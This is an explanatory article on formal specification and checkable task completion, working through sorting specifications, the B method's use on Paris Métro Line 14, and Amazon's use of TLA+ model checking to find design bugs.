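# Formal specification in industry and tasks whose completion can be checked

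## How a precise specification turns "finished" into something a machine can check

A formal specification states what a system must do in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can check whether the system, or its design, meets it. Most software is built without formal methods, the branch of computer science this work belongs to, but a few well-known systems have used them. Engineers wrote formal specifications for the control software of a driverless metro line in Paris and for the designs behind Amazon's cloud services. Researchers in Australia proved that the code of a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, does what its specification describes. This experience is relevant to the question of when anyone can establish that a job is finished without judging it afresh, which now also comes up about work done by AI systems.

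A task has *checkable completion* if the parties agree beforehand on an end condition that a procedure can test, with the same result whoever runs it. Without such a condition, a customer who receives a program from a contractor usually tries it a few times and forms an opinion about whether it is done, and another customer might form a different one.

A *requirement* is what people want from a system, usually stated in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "Remove the duplicates from this list." Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A *formal specification* has to settle which reading is meant. For the second reading, Lahiri gives two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every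 number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. A computer can check both for any input and any result. A system or task is *specifiable* if people can write its important requirements in this form with acceptable effort.

### A sorting program, worked through

First attempts to specify list sorting tend to go wrong, even though the task is familiar. The example below comes from *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing specifications.

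A program must take a list of whole numbers and return it in ascending order. Goldweber and colleagues say that many newcomers to verification make the mistake of specifying only that, for every position *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < *n* − 1, where *n* is the length of the output, the number at position *i* is no greater than the number at position *i* + 1.

A program that always returns the empty list can be proved to meet a specification that requires only sorted output. Its output has length 0, so the condition covers the positions with 0 ≤ *i* < −1, and there are none. A program that returned 1, 42, 100 for the input 1, 6, 7, 2 would also pass, because the condition doesn't relate the output to the input.

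What is missing is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, and even this takes some care to write down. A tempting version is that the same numbers appear in both lists. F*'s *Case Study* on Quicksort, part of the tutorial for a programming language built for proofs, starts with this version and flags it as deliberately weak: a program could keep only one copy of a repeated number, so that 5, 3, 5 became 3, 5. The repair is to count occurrences. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter, has the standard definition, which in words comes to this:

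> A function *sort* is a correct sorting function if, for every list *xs*,
> (1) *sort*(*xs*) is in ascending order, and
> (2) *sort*(*xs*) is a rearrangement of *xs*, meaning that every number occurs exactly as often in *sort*(*xs*) as in *xs*.

The program that returns the empty list now fails on 1, 6, 7, 2, because 1 occurs once in the input and never in the output. A program that returns its input unchanged meets condition (2) but fails condition (1). For whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output for each input, here 1, 2, 6, 7, but they allow any method of producing it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a research post on the Proofs and Intuitions blog, contrasts this with the specification "the output is the list that merge sort produces", which is technically also a specification but ties everyone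 to one algorithm.

Specifications can also be too strong. If condition (2) required the output to equal the input, no sorting program could comply, since only lists already in order would pass. This error makes the proof fail, so the developer looks for the fault, quite possibly in the code first. When a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. A specification that is too strong can also go unnoticed. Many specifications include a *precondition*, an assumption about the inputs, and if no input satisfies it, every program passes.

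### Meeting the specification and having the right one

The sorting example shows that "finished" can mean either that the work meets the specification or that the specification captures what people wanted. A machine can check only whether the work meets the specification. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that the program and the specification are both formal objects, so the comparison between them can be defined mechanically, whereas the user's intent is informal and no algorithm can compare a formal object with it. An older version of the textbook chapter *Insertion sort* states bluntly that "you can't prove that you have the right specification".

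Even the corrected sorting specification has a gap, because it doesn't limit running time. Bogosort shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, so its output satisfies conditions (1) and (2) whenever it stops. But a customer who needed a million records sorted within hours would not call the job finished. Proving that a program always terminates, as the Quicksort tutorial does, helps a little but still doesn't limit how long the program may take. If speed matters, somebody has to notice the omission and add a condition.

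Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 generated for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that the empty list satisfies it, as in the sorting example. Lahiri's own pair of conditions for removing duplicates has a smaller gap. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the result 1, 1, 3, 4 passes both, because neither condition forbids repeating a number in the result. Beyond such small exercises, Goldweber and colleagues found ten errors in the specifications of six real verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services.

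People can gather evidence that a specification is right, short of proof. One way is to write it twice. The textbook chapter defines "in ascending order" once by comparing neighbours and again by comparing any two positions, then has students prove that the definitions agree. Another way, which Lahiri favours, is to test the specification on sample inputs and outputs before any program exists, checking that it accepts correct outputs and rejects corrupted ones. For example, the first sorting specification accepts an empty output for the input 1, 6, 7, 2, so testing that pair exposes the error, provided someone thinks to try it.

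So the customer still has to judge the specification, but it is usually shorter than the program and needs only one reading for any number of versions of the program. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that the kernel's abstract specification was about a third of the size of the C code and used simpler concepts. The paper grants the cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has precisely the same bugs as the specification. It replies that whole classes of bugs still disappear, and that the remaining ones are in a text that people can reason about faster.

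### Systems that keep running

Unlike a sorting program, which takes an input, returns an output and stops, a metro controller or a storage service is supposed to run indefinitely. Its specification therefore describes *states* (the values of everything in the system at one moment) and the steps from one state to the next.

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. In the seL4 kernel, for example, no two kernel objects may overlap in memory. A *safety property* holds if something bad never happens. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* gives the example that the system never loses or corrupts committed data. A *liveness property* holds if something good eventually happens, and the paper's example is that the system eventually responds to every request it receives.

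Specifications like these usually need both safety and liveness properties, for the same reason that the sorting specification needed two conditions. A storage service that rejects every request never loses committed data, because it never has any, so it meets the safety property but is as useless as the program that returns the empty list. The liveness property is also weak, because a reply after a hundred years still counts as "eventually".

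Invariants are the main tool for proving safety. If an invariant holds in the starting state, and every possible step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds, then it holds however long the system runs. To prove safety, it is then enough to show that no state satisfying the invariant violates the safety property. Amazon's engineers found that the hard part is thinking of an invariant strong enough to rule out every violation.

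*Refinement* holds between two descriptions of the same system when the more abstract one allows every behaviour of the more detailed one. In seL4's abstract specification, the scheduler (the part that decides which program runs next) may pick any thread that is ready to run, or none. The detailed version picks by priority and has threads take turns, and the abstract version allows every choice it makes. Anything true of all the abstract behaviours must also be true of all the detailed ones, so engineers can prove a safety property about the short abstract description and know that it holds for the detailed one. They can do this through as many levels of refinement as they like, down to something close to the running code.

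### Three strengths of check

Given a specification, there are three ways to check work against it, and they differ in how many cases the verdict covers.

The easiest way to check a program is to run tests on chosen inputs. *Specifications in Practice*, a course chapter that states the two sorting conditions in the proof language Lean, first checks a small sorting program on a few particular lists. Anyone who runs the tests gets the same result, so they do make a task's completion checkable. But they cover only those lists, so a program that failed on every list longer than a thousand entries would still pass.

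Exhaustive exploration of a finite model is stronger. It requires restricting the problem until a computer can try every case. For example, there are only 341 lists of at most four numbers when each number is 1, 2, 3 or 4. For systems that keep running, a *model checker* explores the reachable states of a finite model and reports any that break a stated property. TLC, the model checker Amazon uses, works outward from the starting states through every possible next step, including failures and awkward orders of events. When it finds a violation, it shows the sequence of steps that led there. The search covers every reachable state of the model, but whether the result carries over to a larger system is a matter of confidence. Amazon's engineers say they choose an instance that they consider large enough.

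A proof covers all inputs, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever try. The course chapter's program is insertion sort, which sorts everything after the first number and then inserts that number in its place. Inserting a number in its place in an ascending list leaves the list ascending, and it adds one occurrence of that number while changing no other count. So if the program is right for all lists of a given length, it is right for lists one longer. Since it is also right for the empty list, which is already in order, it is right for all lists. People write such arguments in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step; the seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL. Writing a proof takes human ingenuity, and the kernel's proof took a lot of it. The checker can be small, and it rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, which is why Kleppmann's blog post *Prediction* (2025)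 describes proofs as an ideal job for AI agents.

Even an exhaustive check of a design does not rule out bugs in the code later written from it. Engineers at Amazon who learn about the company's method usually ask how anyone knows that the code correctly implements the verified design, and the published answer is "we do not know".

### The three cases side by side

Every verdict also depends on things outside the check. An *environment assumption* is something engineers take as true of the hardware, the network, the operators or other software. Amazon, for example, assumes that a process keeps its local state as long as it has not restarted. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the verdict to mean what it appears to mean. For seL4 in 2009, it included the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the kernel's boot code, none of which the proof covered.

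The metro line is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, in service since October 1998 (*Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, 2020). It was the first industrial use of the B method (Leuschel, *Programming in B*, 2024). Engineers using B to develop software write an abstract specification, refine it step by step into something close to code, and prove that each step conforms to the one before.

| Case | What people specified | What they checked | Against what, and how |
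|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Métro Line 14, opened in 1998 | Safety-critical control functions | Each more detailed model, down to the one that becomes code | The more abstract model above it, by proof |
| seL4, proved in 2009 | The effect of every kernel operation that a user program can observe | The kernel's C code | The abstract specification, by proof in Isabelle/HOL |
| Amazon Web Services, since 2011 | Designs of distributed services, together with the failures around them | The designs, without the running code | Safety and liveness properties, mainly by exhaustive exploration of finite models |

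Line 14 and Amazon's services are commercial products, while seL4 began as a research project. Everyone who wrote the 2009 seL4 paper worked at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and most also worked at a university. They wrote that the proof effort "includes significant research". They wanted to know whether a complete, general-purpose kernel could be proved correct down to its C code, a question no metro operator or cloud provider would have paid to answer at the time.

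## Paris Métro Line 14: refining a specification into code with the B method

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris Métro, paid for proofs because an earlier safety-critical program had been very hard to check. In the late 1980s, RATP brought SACEM, an automatic train protection system, into service on line A of the RER, the express network that crosses Paris, to cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two without any loss of safety. *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994), written by two employees of the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom, describes SACEM as the first French signalling system in which software played a major role in safety-critical functions. Engineers knew how to build safe electromechanical devices but had no similar procedures for programs.

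Bonvoisin, the head of the operator's division for reliability and safety, reports in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* that SACEM's application software ran to more than 60,000 lines. The developers tried to prove the software correct after it was written. They attached to each piece of code a condition that should hold before it runs and a *postcondition* that should hold afterwards, then proved that the code leads from the first to the second. Such a proof shows little if the postcondition is wrong, and the certification authorities asked for a check on the postconditions as well. Engineers therefore wrote a formal specification of the existing safety-critical modules and derived new postconditions from it, which Dehbonei and Mejia found more adequate and more complete. Bonvoisin reports that this work exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before the system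 carried passengers.

The mathematician Jean-Raymond Abrial took part in this work. Bonvoisin says it used Z, Abrial's earlier specification language, while Dehbonei and Mejia say it used B, his newer method, which was little more than a sketch at the time. Z describes what a system does. B also covers how the program does it, so engineers could write a specification first and refine it into code. *The Big Picture* (Lecomte, 2021) reports that RATP, the French railways and the transport research institute INRETS spent three million euros over five years on strengthening the prototype tool. The result was Atelier B, which Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, used on Line 14 under the project name Météor.

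### From prose to an abstract model

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes three kinds of control computer on the line: one for the whole line, one for each section of track and one on each train. The section computer works out a *target* for every automatic train, a point on the track that the train must not pass. This is harder because the designers also allowed trains with drivers and no onboard equipment. Those trains don't report their position, so the computer works it out from track sensors and its own map of where trains were a moment before. It repeats the whole calculation as a single task in a fixed cycle of 360 milliseconds, which made the software easier to specify than a program whose parts interrupt one another.

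Engineers began with a functional specification of the whole system in ordinary language. They divided it among the computers and wrote software requirements for each one. They used B only for the safety-critical part. According to Boulanger's later slides, *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, each computer also ran separate applications for ordinary functions and for data transmission.

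The next step was to restate the software requirements as an *abstract model*, which fixes the variables, the invariants and the effect of each operation but leaves open how the program will compute that effect. The invariants that matter most for safety come from an analysis that people do before any modelling. At GEC-Alsthom, as Dehbonei and Mejia describe it, a safety team outlined the constraints that the system had to respect, and the design team rewrote these as relations among variables. One of their examples is:

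> current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

The arrow ⇒ means "implies". This invariant requires the order to brake, which is the only thing the program controls. It doesn't forbid the train from going too fast, because no program can guarantee a train's speed on a wet rail or a steep slope.

### Proving that the abstract model is consistent

A B model consists of *machines*, each with variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. A toy machine, far smaller than anything on Line 14, shows what the proofs are about. It must ensure that the doors are closed whenever the train is moving.

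```
MACHINE Train
SETS DOOR_STATE = {open, closed}
VARIABLES moving, doors
INVARIANT
    moving ∈ BOOL ∧ doors ∈ DOOR_STATE
    ∧ (moving = TRUE ⇒ doors = closed)
INITIALISATION
    moving, doors := FALSE, closed
OPERATIONS
    depart      =  PRE doors = closed  THEN moving := TRUE  END ;
    stop        =  BEGIN moving := FALSE END ;
    open_doors  =  PRE moving = FALSE  THEN doors := open   END ;
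    close_doors =  BEGIN doors := closed END
END
```

The sign := gives a variable a new value, and PRE introduces a precondition. From this text Atelier B generates *proof obligations*, the individual statements that somebody must prove before the machine counts as consistent. For each operation, the obligation has the form

> I ∧ P ⇒ [S]I

Here *I* is the invariant, *P* is the precondition and *S* is what the operation does. [*S*]*I* is the condition that must hold before *S* to guarantee that *I* holds after it. When *S* is an assignment, the tool gets this condition by replacing the variable in *I* with the new value.

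For the operation *depart*, *S* is moving := TRUE. Leaving aside the two conditions that only fix the type of each variable, *I* is moving = TRUE ⇒ doors = closed. Writing TRUE in place of moving gives TRUE = TRUE ⇒ doors = closed, which is the same as doors = closed. The whole obligation is then

> (moving = TRUE ⇒ doors = closed) ∧ doors = closed ⇒ doors = closed

This is true whatever the variables are, because the conclusion already appears among the assumptions. If the engineer forgets the precondition, *P* disappears and what remains is

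> (moving = TRUE ⇒ doors = closed) ⇒ doors = closed

Now moving = FALSE and doors = open is a counterexample. The assumption holds because the train is standing still, but the conclusion is false. A train stopped at a platform with its doors open is in an ordinary, safe state, but the flawed *depart* would send it off with the doors still open. No one has to think of this case in advance, because a false obligation cannot be proved and stays on the list until someone corrects the machine.

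Because of the precondition, each module that calls *depart* gets a proof obligation to show that the doors are closed at that moment. The engineer could instead write IF doors = closed THEN moving := TRUE END, which does nothing if the doors are open and so needs no precondition. Either the doors are closed and the argument above applies, or nothing changes and the invariant still holds.

Another obligation is that the starting state satisfies the invariant, which it does here because the train starts at rest. Once all the obligations are proved, the invariant holds in every state that the operations can reach. The obligations don't require the train to move, though, so every proof would still succeed if *depart* did nothing.

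### Refining the model into something a computer can run

The abstract model may use sets, which ordinary programming languages at the time did not offer, and may leave choices open. Engineers remove both in stages. In a *data refinement* they replace a mathematical object with one that a program can store. Dehbonei and Mejia give the example of replacing a set with a linked list, where the operation that adds an element must first check that the element isn't already there. In an *algorithm refinement* engineers make the choices that the abstract model left open, such as the order of two actions. The result is the *concrete model*.

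For each operation there is again a proof obligation. Suppose the abstract operation is *S*, its concrete version is *T*, and *J* is the condition that links the concrete variables to the abstract ones. If *T* has no precondition of its own, the obligation is

> I ∧ J ∧ P ⇒ [T] ¬[S] ¬J

The symbol ¬ means "not", so [*S*]¬*J* means that every outcome of *S* breaks the link, and ¬[*S*]¬*J* means that at least one outcome preserves it. The full formula means that if the two versions start in linked states and the precondition holds, every possible outcome of the concrete operation matches a possible outcome of the abstract operation.

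Take an invented operation that sets a train's target. The abstract version chooses any whole number of metres from 0 up to a limit, which is never negative. The concrete version leaves a margin and computes limit − 10. The link is that both versions end up with the same target, so the obligation comes down to

> 0 ≤ limit − 10 ≤ limit

A target of limit − 10 is allowed when the limit is 500 metres. When the limit is 4 metres, the target would be −6, which the abstract version never allows, so the proof fails. The engineer can fix this by setting the target to the larger of limit − 10 and 0. A target of limit + 5 would fail for every limit, and this is the error that matters for safety because it puts the target beyond the limit.

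By the last stage, the model contains only what a simple programming language can express. In the GEC-Alsthom projects, that ruled out pointers, floating-point numbers and memory allocated at run time. Loops are allowed, but B requires the engineer to give a whole number that falls with each pass and never drops below zero, so the proof also covers termination.

### Translation and the coded processor

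Two independent translators then turned the concrete model into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. The B proofs do not cover the translators, so two were used because a mistake in one shows up as a disagreement between them unless the other contains the same mistake.

The Ada program still has to go through a compiler and run on hardware. Matra's engineers combined B with the Vital Coded Processor, a computer that carries a check code along with every value (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999, *Météor*). SACEM had already used a coded processor.

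A simplified version of the scheme stores each number *x* as 97*x* plus a small signature that belongs to the variable. If *a* holds 5 and has the signature 3, while *b* holds 7 and has the signature 11, the stored numbers are 488 and 690, and their sum is 1178. Dividing 1178 by 97 leaves a remainder of 14, which is 3 + 11. A tool can work out this remainder beforehand from the source program, without knowing the values of *a* and *b*. If a faulty circuit adds 4 to the result, the remainder becomes 18. If the compiler makes the program fetch a variable with the signature 20 instead of *b*, the remainder becomes 23. In either case, the system can withhold its outputs so that trains stop. Real coded processors use a far larger number than 97, so a random corruption is very unlikely to leave the right remainder. They also add a component that changes with each cycle, to expose values left over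 from an earlier one.

The coded processor runs a wrong program just as faithfully as a right one, so it can't replace the proofs. The different safeguards line up with the places where an error can enter:

| Where the mistake arises | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| Restating the prose requirements as the abstract model | People who compare the two, and functional tests |
| An abstract operation that can break an invariant | The consistency proof |
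| A concrete operation that does what the abstract one never allows | The refinement proof |
| Translation from B to Ada | The other translator |
| Compilation, and hardware faults while the program runs | The Vital Coded Processor |
| The data that describe the track and the trains | Separate checks on the data |

### 27,800 lemmas

Behm and colleagues report 115,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada. Boulanger and Gallardo give 150,000 lines of Ada, but their figure includes the data. The B models produced 27,800 proof obligations, which the project called *lemmas*. Atelier B's prover, customised by Matra, proved 92% of them automatically. Engineers proved the other 2,254 interactively, with a person guiding the proof and the tool checking each step.

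Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, says that only 83% of the proof for Line 14 was automatic. He may have counted only the proofs done by the standard tool. The figure may also come from a different program, since *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports 83% for a typical train-protection program with 23,000 proof obligations, and that program can't be Line 14 because the size doesn't match.

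Matra also required the share of lemmas proved automatically to reach thresholds of 90% and 80% before work on the models could move on. This was probably meant to avoid wasted manual work. The lemmas the prover fails to prove include true ones that are too hard for it and false ones that point to errors. Sorting them by hand is slow, and much of the work is lost if the model changes afterwards. Running the prover takes very little effort by comparison, and a low share is an early sign that the model may still be wrong or needlessly complicated. But even at 90%, one lemma in ten is still unproved, and the one about the doors could be among them. An engineer can also raise the share by weakening an invariant, since weaker statements are easier to prove.

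To reach 92%, Matra's engineers had added their own rules to the prover. Each rule lets the tool replace one statement with another, so a false rule lets it prove false lemmas. It is easy to write a false rule by mistake. For example, the rule that dividing *a* by *b* and then multiplying by *b* gives *a* fails in whole-number arithmetic, where 7 divided by 2 is 3, and 3 times 2 is 6. The project checked its added rules and found errors among them.

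So the prover needed validation too. RATP brought in outside experts to examine it, and specialists built a second prover, on a different principle, to check most of the rules. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand, and developers wrote a third, small prover to check the second. An earlier article with the same title, *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2009), describes these checks and calls the process time- and resource-consuming. RATP had about as many people checking the development process and its documents as the supplier had engineers writing the software.

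Whether B paid for itself depends on which costs are included. Leuschel quotes Didier Essamé and Daniel Dollé, who reported on the use of B for New York's Canarsie line, as saying that B is cheaper than conventional development if one includes validation and sometimes certification. They had a stake in the method, and by then they had the tools and experience that RATP had paid for on Line 14.

### Comparing the model with the prose

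Every proof on Line 14 relies on the abstract model, and people had to check by reading that the model agreed with the requirements. Behm and colleagues call this manual comparison the most complicated step of the validation.

The 2009 article explains why. Railway requirements use technical jargon whose meaning specialists know but don't write down, and making it explicit can turn a sentence of two or three lines into a full page of logic. The reader has to know both railway signalling and B, and has to notice omissions as well as errors. The article describes the comparison as highly subject to human error and recommends extensive simulation of the whole system.

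The project set four conditions that all had to hold before development counted as finished:

1. The requirements were mature. A machine can count the open questions or the changes made in the past month, but whether the text has settled is a judgement about what people will still want.
2. The reviews had passed. A machine can confirm that the reviewers signed, but it can't tell whether they read the page of logic correctly.
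3. The proofs were done. Here a machine can decide, and anyone who runs the prover on the same model gets the same answer. The answer is only as good as the prover and its added rules.
4. The nominal tests, which exercise normal operation, had passed. A machine can run them and compare the results with the expected ones, after people have chosen the tests and written down what to expect.

The fourth condition catches errors that the third can miss, such as the train whose *depart* operation does nothing. A single test of a normal departure would expose that error. The value of the third condition depends on the first two, which need human judgement. If the requirements change after the proofs are complete, some of the proofs have to be redone.

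### What RATP's own validation found

According to Boulanger and Gallardo, RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, independently of the supplier and by different methods. RATP's team went back to the specification documents, criticised each function and drew up its own list of safety properties. It then built a separate model of each function in ASA+, a tool for simulating systems that move from state to state. The team derived tests from these models, ran them on the real equipment connected to a simulator, and checked the results against the models.

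The B proofs could not establish some of these properties. One that Boulanger lists requires the train locations computed by the section equipment to agree with the actual locations of the trains. A proof about a program can relate its variables to one another, but comparing them with the trains requires information from outside the program, which the simulator supplied on the test bench.

The team produced 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests. It raised 400 criticisms of safety in the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. Boulanger and Gallardo state that the developers corrected every safety-critical anomaly before the final release. Proving the code against the specifications could not have helped with the 400 criticisms, because they concerned the specifications themselves.

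The 110 anomalies are harder to interpret, because the 2009 article claims that nobody detected a bug after the proofs, whether in functional validation, integration or on-site tests. Both accounts can be true if the anomalies belong to versions that Matra had not finished proving, or if the team counted behaviour that correctly followed a faulty specification as an anomaly. Boulanger and Gallardo don't break down the anomalies in enough detail to tell. But their figures rule out the popular account that nobody ever found anything wrong with the software.

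RATP also checked the data describing the line. The designers had kept the program generic by putting these data, such as the positions of the points and the lengths of the trains, in separate files. A supplier's tool generated the files, so RATP built a tool that reconstructed the description from them and compared the result with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo write that this check alone uncovered a great many errors.

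French regulations have required an independent assessor for urban rail systems since 2002, but Bonvoisin explains that RATP still assesses safety itself, separately from both the supplier and the assessor.

### The "no bug found" record

Most accounts of Line 14 end with the claim that its software never had a bug in service. The 2009 article states that the safety-critical software was still in version 1.0, with no bug detected since the line opened in October 1998. Lecomte gives the same version number for 2010, and the 2020 article repeats that no one had found a bug. Leuschel's 2021 slides make the strongest claim, "no single issue caused by software".

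Most of these statements are connected to ClearSy, the company that develops Atelier B. Both articles and Lecomte's slides come from ClearSy, and Leuschel based his historical overview on an article he had written with Lecomte and others. Boulanger, who worked on RATP's side, adds that the line has been "running without problem" since 1998, but gives no more detail. None of them refers to a published fault log. The claim also covers only the safety-critical programs produced with B, not the data or the other applications on the same computers. Claude Hennebert of RATP was more careful in April 1998, half a year before the opening, when he called the software "almost perfect the first time" (quoted in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, 2024).

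Even so, the record is impressive. RATP extended the line in 2003, 2007 and 2020, and if the program really stayed in version 1.0 throughout, it must have handled the new stations through its data files alone, as the designers intended. More than two decades of daily traffic is also a long test, but it provides evidence mostly about everyday situations and very little about a rare combination of failures that has perhaps never occurred. Lecomte warns that fully proved software is no guarantee, and attributes Météor's success to the effort that went into the system as a whole.

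### What has run on the line since 2024

The original system no longer controls the line. RATP chose Siemens in 2018 to renew the automation. Siemens Mobility (2024) describes the project as replacing the 26-year-old Météor system with its current product, Trainguard MT CBTC, in which trains report their positions by radio. The new system first carried passengers on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*. *Comment Siemens a participé à la modernisation « Bing bang »* (2024), in the trade magazine Ville, Rail & Transports, reports that the switch happened overnight, after RATP had closed the line several times for long tests. The extensions to Orly airport and Saint-Denis-Pleyel opened that June, so they have never run on the 1998 software.

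Two days after the inauguration, CLEARSY announced that the control software "initially developed using the B formal method" continues to guarantee the line's safety. Taken literally, this conflicts with Siemens's account, and Siemens is the better source on what it installed. Both could be right in a looser sense, because parts of the old B models may survive in the new product. The 2009 article reports that Siemens reused existing B models for new metros wherever it could. Bonvoisin also lists a 2011 driverless system on RATP's network that its developers wrote in B. But Siemens doesn't name the method behind Line 14's current software in either of its accounts, so this evidence doesn't justify crediting the B method with the line's safety after February 2024. The 1998 software's record therefore covers at most 25 years and four months, and the last published statements about it date from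 2021.

Journal de l'Économie's *Ligne 14* (2026) reports 820,000 passengers on an average weekday, trains every 85 seconds at peak times since April 2025, and punctuality of 100%, a figure it attributes to the regional transport authority. Boulanger's slides give a service quality of 99.8 for the original system. The last two figures measure *availability*, which is whether trains run when passengers expect them. Making a line safer can reduce its availability. A system that missed a fault would keep its punctuality figure until an accident, whereas a coded processor that finds a wrong remainder stops the trains, which makes the line less punctual but keeps passengers safer.

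## Amazon Web Services: checking a design exhaustively with TLA+

By most accounts, the safety software that opened with Line 14 stayed at version 1.0, but engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, constantly add features and redesign components while customers are using them. They could hardly redo thousands of proofs after every change, so they settled for a weaker check that takes much less work. For the parts of a system that worried them most, they described the design in a few hundred lines and had a computer try everything that could happen in a small version of it.

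Amazon's engineers worried most about losing customers' data. Amazon's storage service S3, launched in 2006, keeps copies of that data on many machines. Machines crash, disks fail, and messages arrive late or never. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) explains that engineers tend to design for the case where nothing goes wrong, then add protection against the failures they can think of, but not against combinations they consider extremely rare. By 2013, S3 was handling 1.1 million requests per second, so a one-in-a-billion event would occur about every fifteen minutes. Reviews and stress tests still left subtle bugs, and some of the most dangerous were in the design. The code did what its designers intended, but they had overlooked a rare sequence of events.

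### A design with thirteen states

TLA+ is a specification language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport based on set theory and logic. A TLA+ specification describes the states a system may start in and the steps it may take from each state. Engineers write the properties the system should have in the same language.

Newcombe and colleagues included no specifications in their paper because they feared the notation would put readers off, but a small one is readable with some help. Suppose two processes, A and B, share a counter that starts at 0, and each has to add 1 to it. Each process reads the counter into a private copy and later writes back the copy plus 1. When both have finished, the counter should be 2.

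```
CONSTANTS A, B
VARIABLES counter, copy, stage

Init     ≜  ∧ counter = 0
            ∧ copy  = [p ∈ {A, B} ↦ 0]
            ∧ stage = [p ∈ {A, B} ↦ "read"]

Read(p)  ≜  ∧ stage[p] = "read"
            ∧ copy′  = [copy EXCEPT ![p] = counter]
            ∧ stage′ = [stage EXCEPT ![p] = "write"]
            ∧ counter′ = counter

Write(p) ≜  ∧ stage[p] = "write"
            ∧ counter′ = copy[p] + 1
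            ∧ stage′ = [stage EXCEPT ![p] = "done"]
            ∧ copy′ = copy

Next     ≜  ∃ p ∈ {A, B} : Read(p) ∨ Write(p)

Correct  ≜  (stage[A] = "done" ∧ stage[B] = "done") ⇒ counter = 2
```

The sign ≜ means "is defined as", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ∃ means "there is". A prime marks a variable's value after the step, so counter′ = copy[p] + 1 means that counter after the step equals copy[p] before the step, plus 1. EXCEPT changes the entry for one process and leaves the other unchanged. *Init* describes the starting state, *Next* describes the permitted steps, and *Correct* is the property to check.

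TLC, the model checker for TLA+, works outward from the starting state and records the states it has reached, so it examines each one only once. For the counter, the search ends after 13 states.

| Steps taken | Where things can stand | States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither process has read the counter | 1 |
| 1 | One process has read 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Both have read 0, or one has finished and the counter is 1 | 3 |
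| 3 | One has finished, and the other holds a copy that is either up to date (1) or stale (0) | 4 |
| 4 | Both have finished, with the counter at 2 (two states, which differ in the private copies) or at 1 | 3 |

*Correct* fails in only one of the 13 states, the last one, in which both processes have finished and the counter is 1. TLC prints the route to it:

1. A reads 0.
2. B reads 0.
3. A writes 1.
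4. B writes 1.

B has overwritten A's work, so one increment is lost. TLC searches outward one step at a time, so no shorter sequence of steps leads to a failure, and the engineer gets the simplest example to study.

The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders, and four of these lose an increment. A test on a real machine would still rarely show the bug, because one process has to act in the tiny gap between the other's read and write. TLC checks every order, regardless of how likely it is.

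One fix is to make each process read and write in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The model then has four reachable states, and *Correct* holds in all of them. This result applies only if the code also does both in one step, so if a programmer codes them as two operations, the original bug returns and the model will still pass.

*Correct* is a safety property, so a design in which neither process ever took a step would satisfy it. The matching liveness property is that both processes eventually finish. TLA+ specifications normally allow a system to stop at any point, so the engineer must add the assumption that a process that can take a step will not wait forever. TLC must then look for endless behaviours in which the processes never both finish, which is more work than checking states one at a time.

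### Bugs that reviews and tests had missed

Chris Newcombe, an Amazon engineer, was unhappy with the quality of several distributed systems he had designed or reviewed. At first he didn't consider formal methods, because the common view was that they suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind when researcher Pamela Zave used the modelling language Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected protocol from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy but found no practical way to describe the data structures he needed. He then came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper by Lamport. His colleagues had no spare time to learn it until Amazon launched DynamoDB, a database service, in January 2012.

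DynamoDB keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who created its replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also run long stress tests on real hardware and written detailed informal proofs that exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification within a couple of weeks. He checked it with TLC on a cluster of ten rented machines, each with eight processor cores and 23 GB of memory.

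TLC found no errors in a small, complicated part of the algorithm, but in the broader fault-tolerant algorithm it found a bug that could lose data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest route to the bug had 35 steps, compared with four in the counter example. Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. Rath later found two more serious bugs in other algorithms. In a comment on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, a post by Amazon's James Hamilton on his blog Perspectives, Rath wrote that the traces made the problems easy to understand and that the fixes were easy too.

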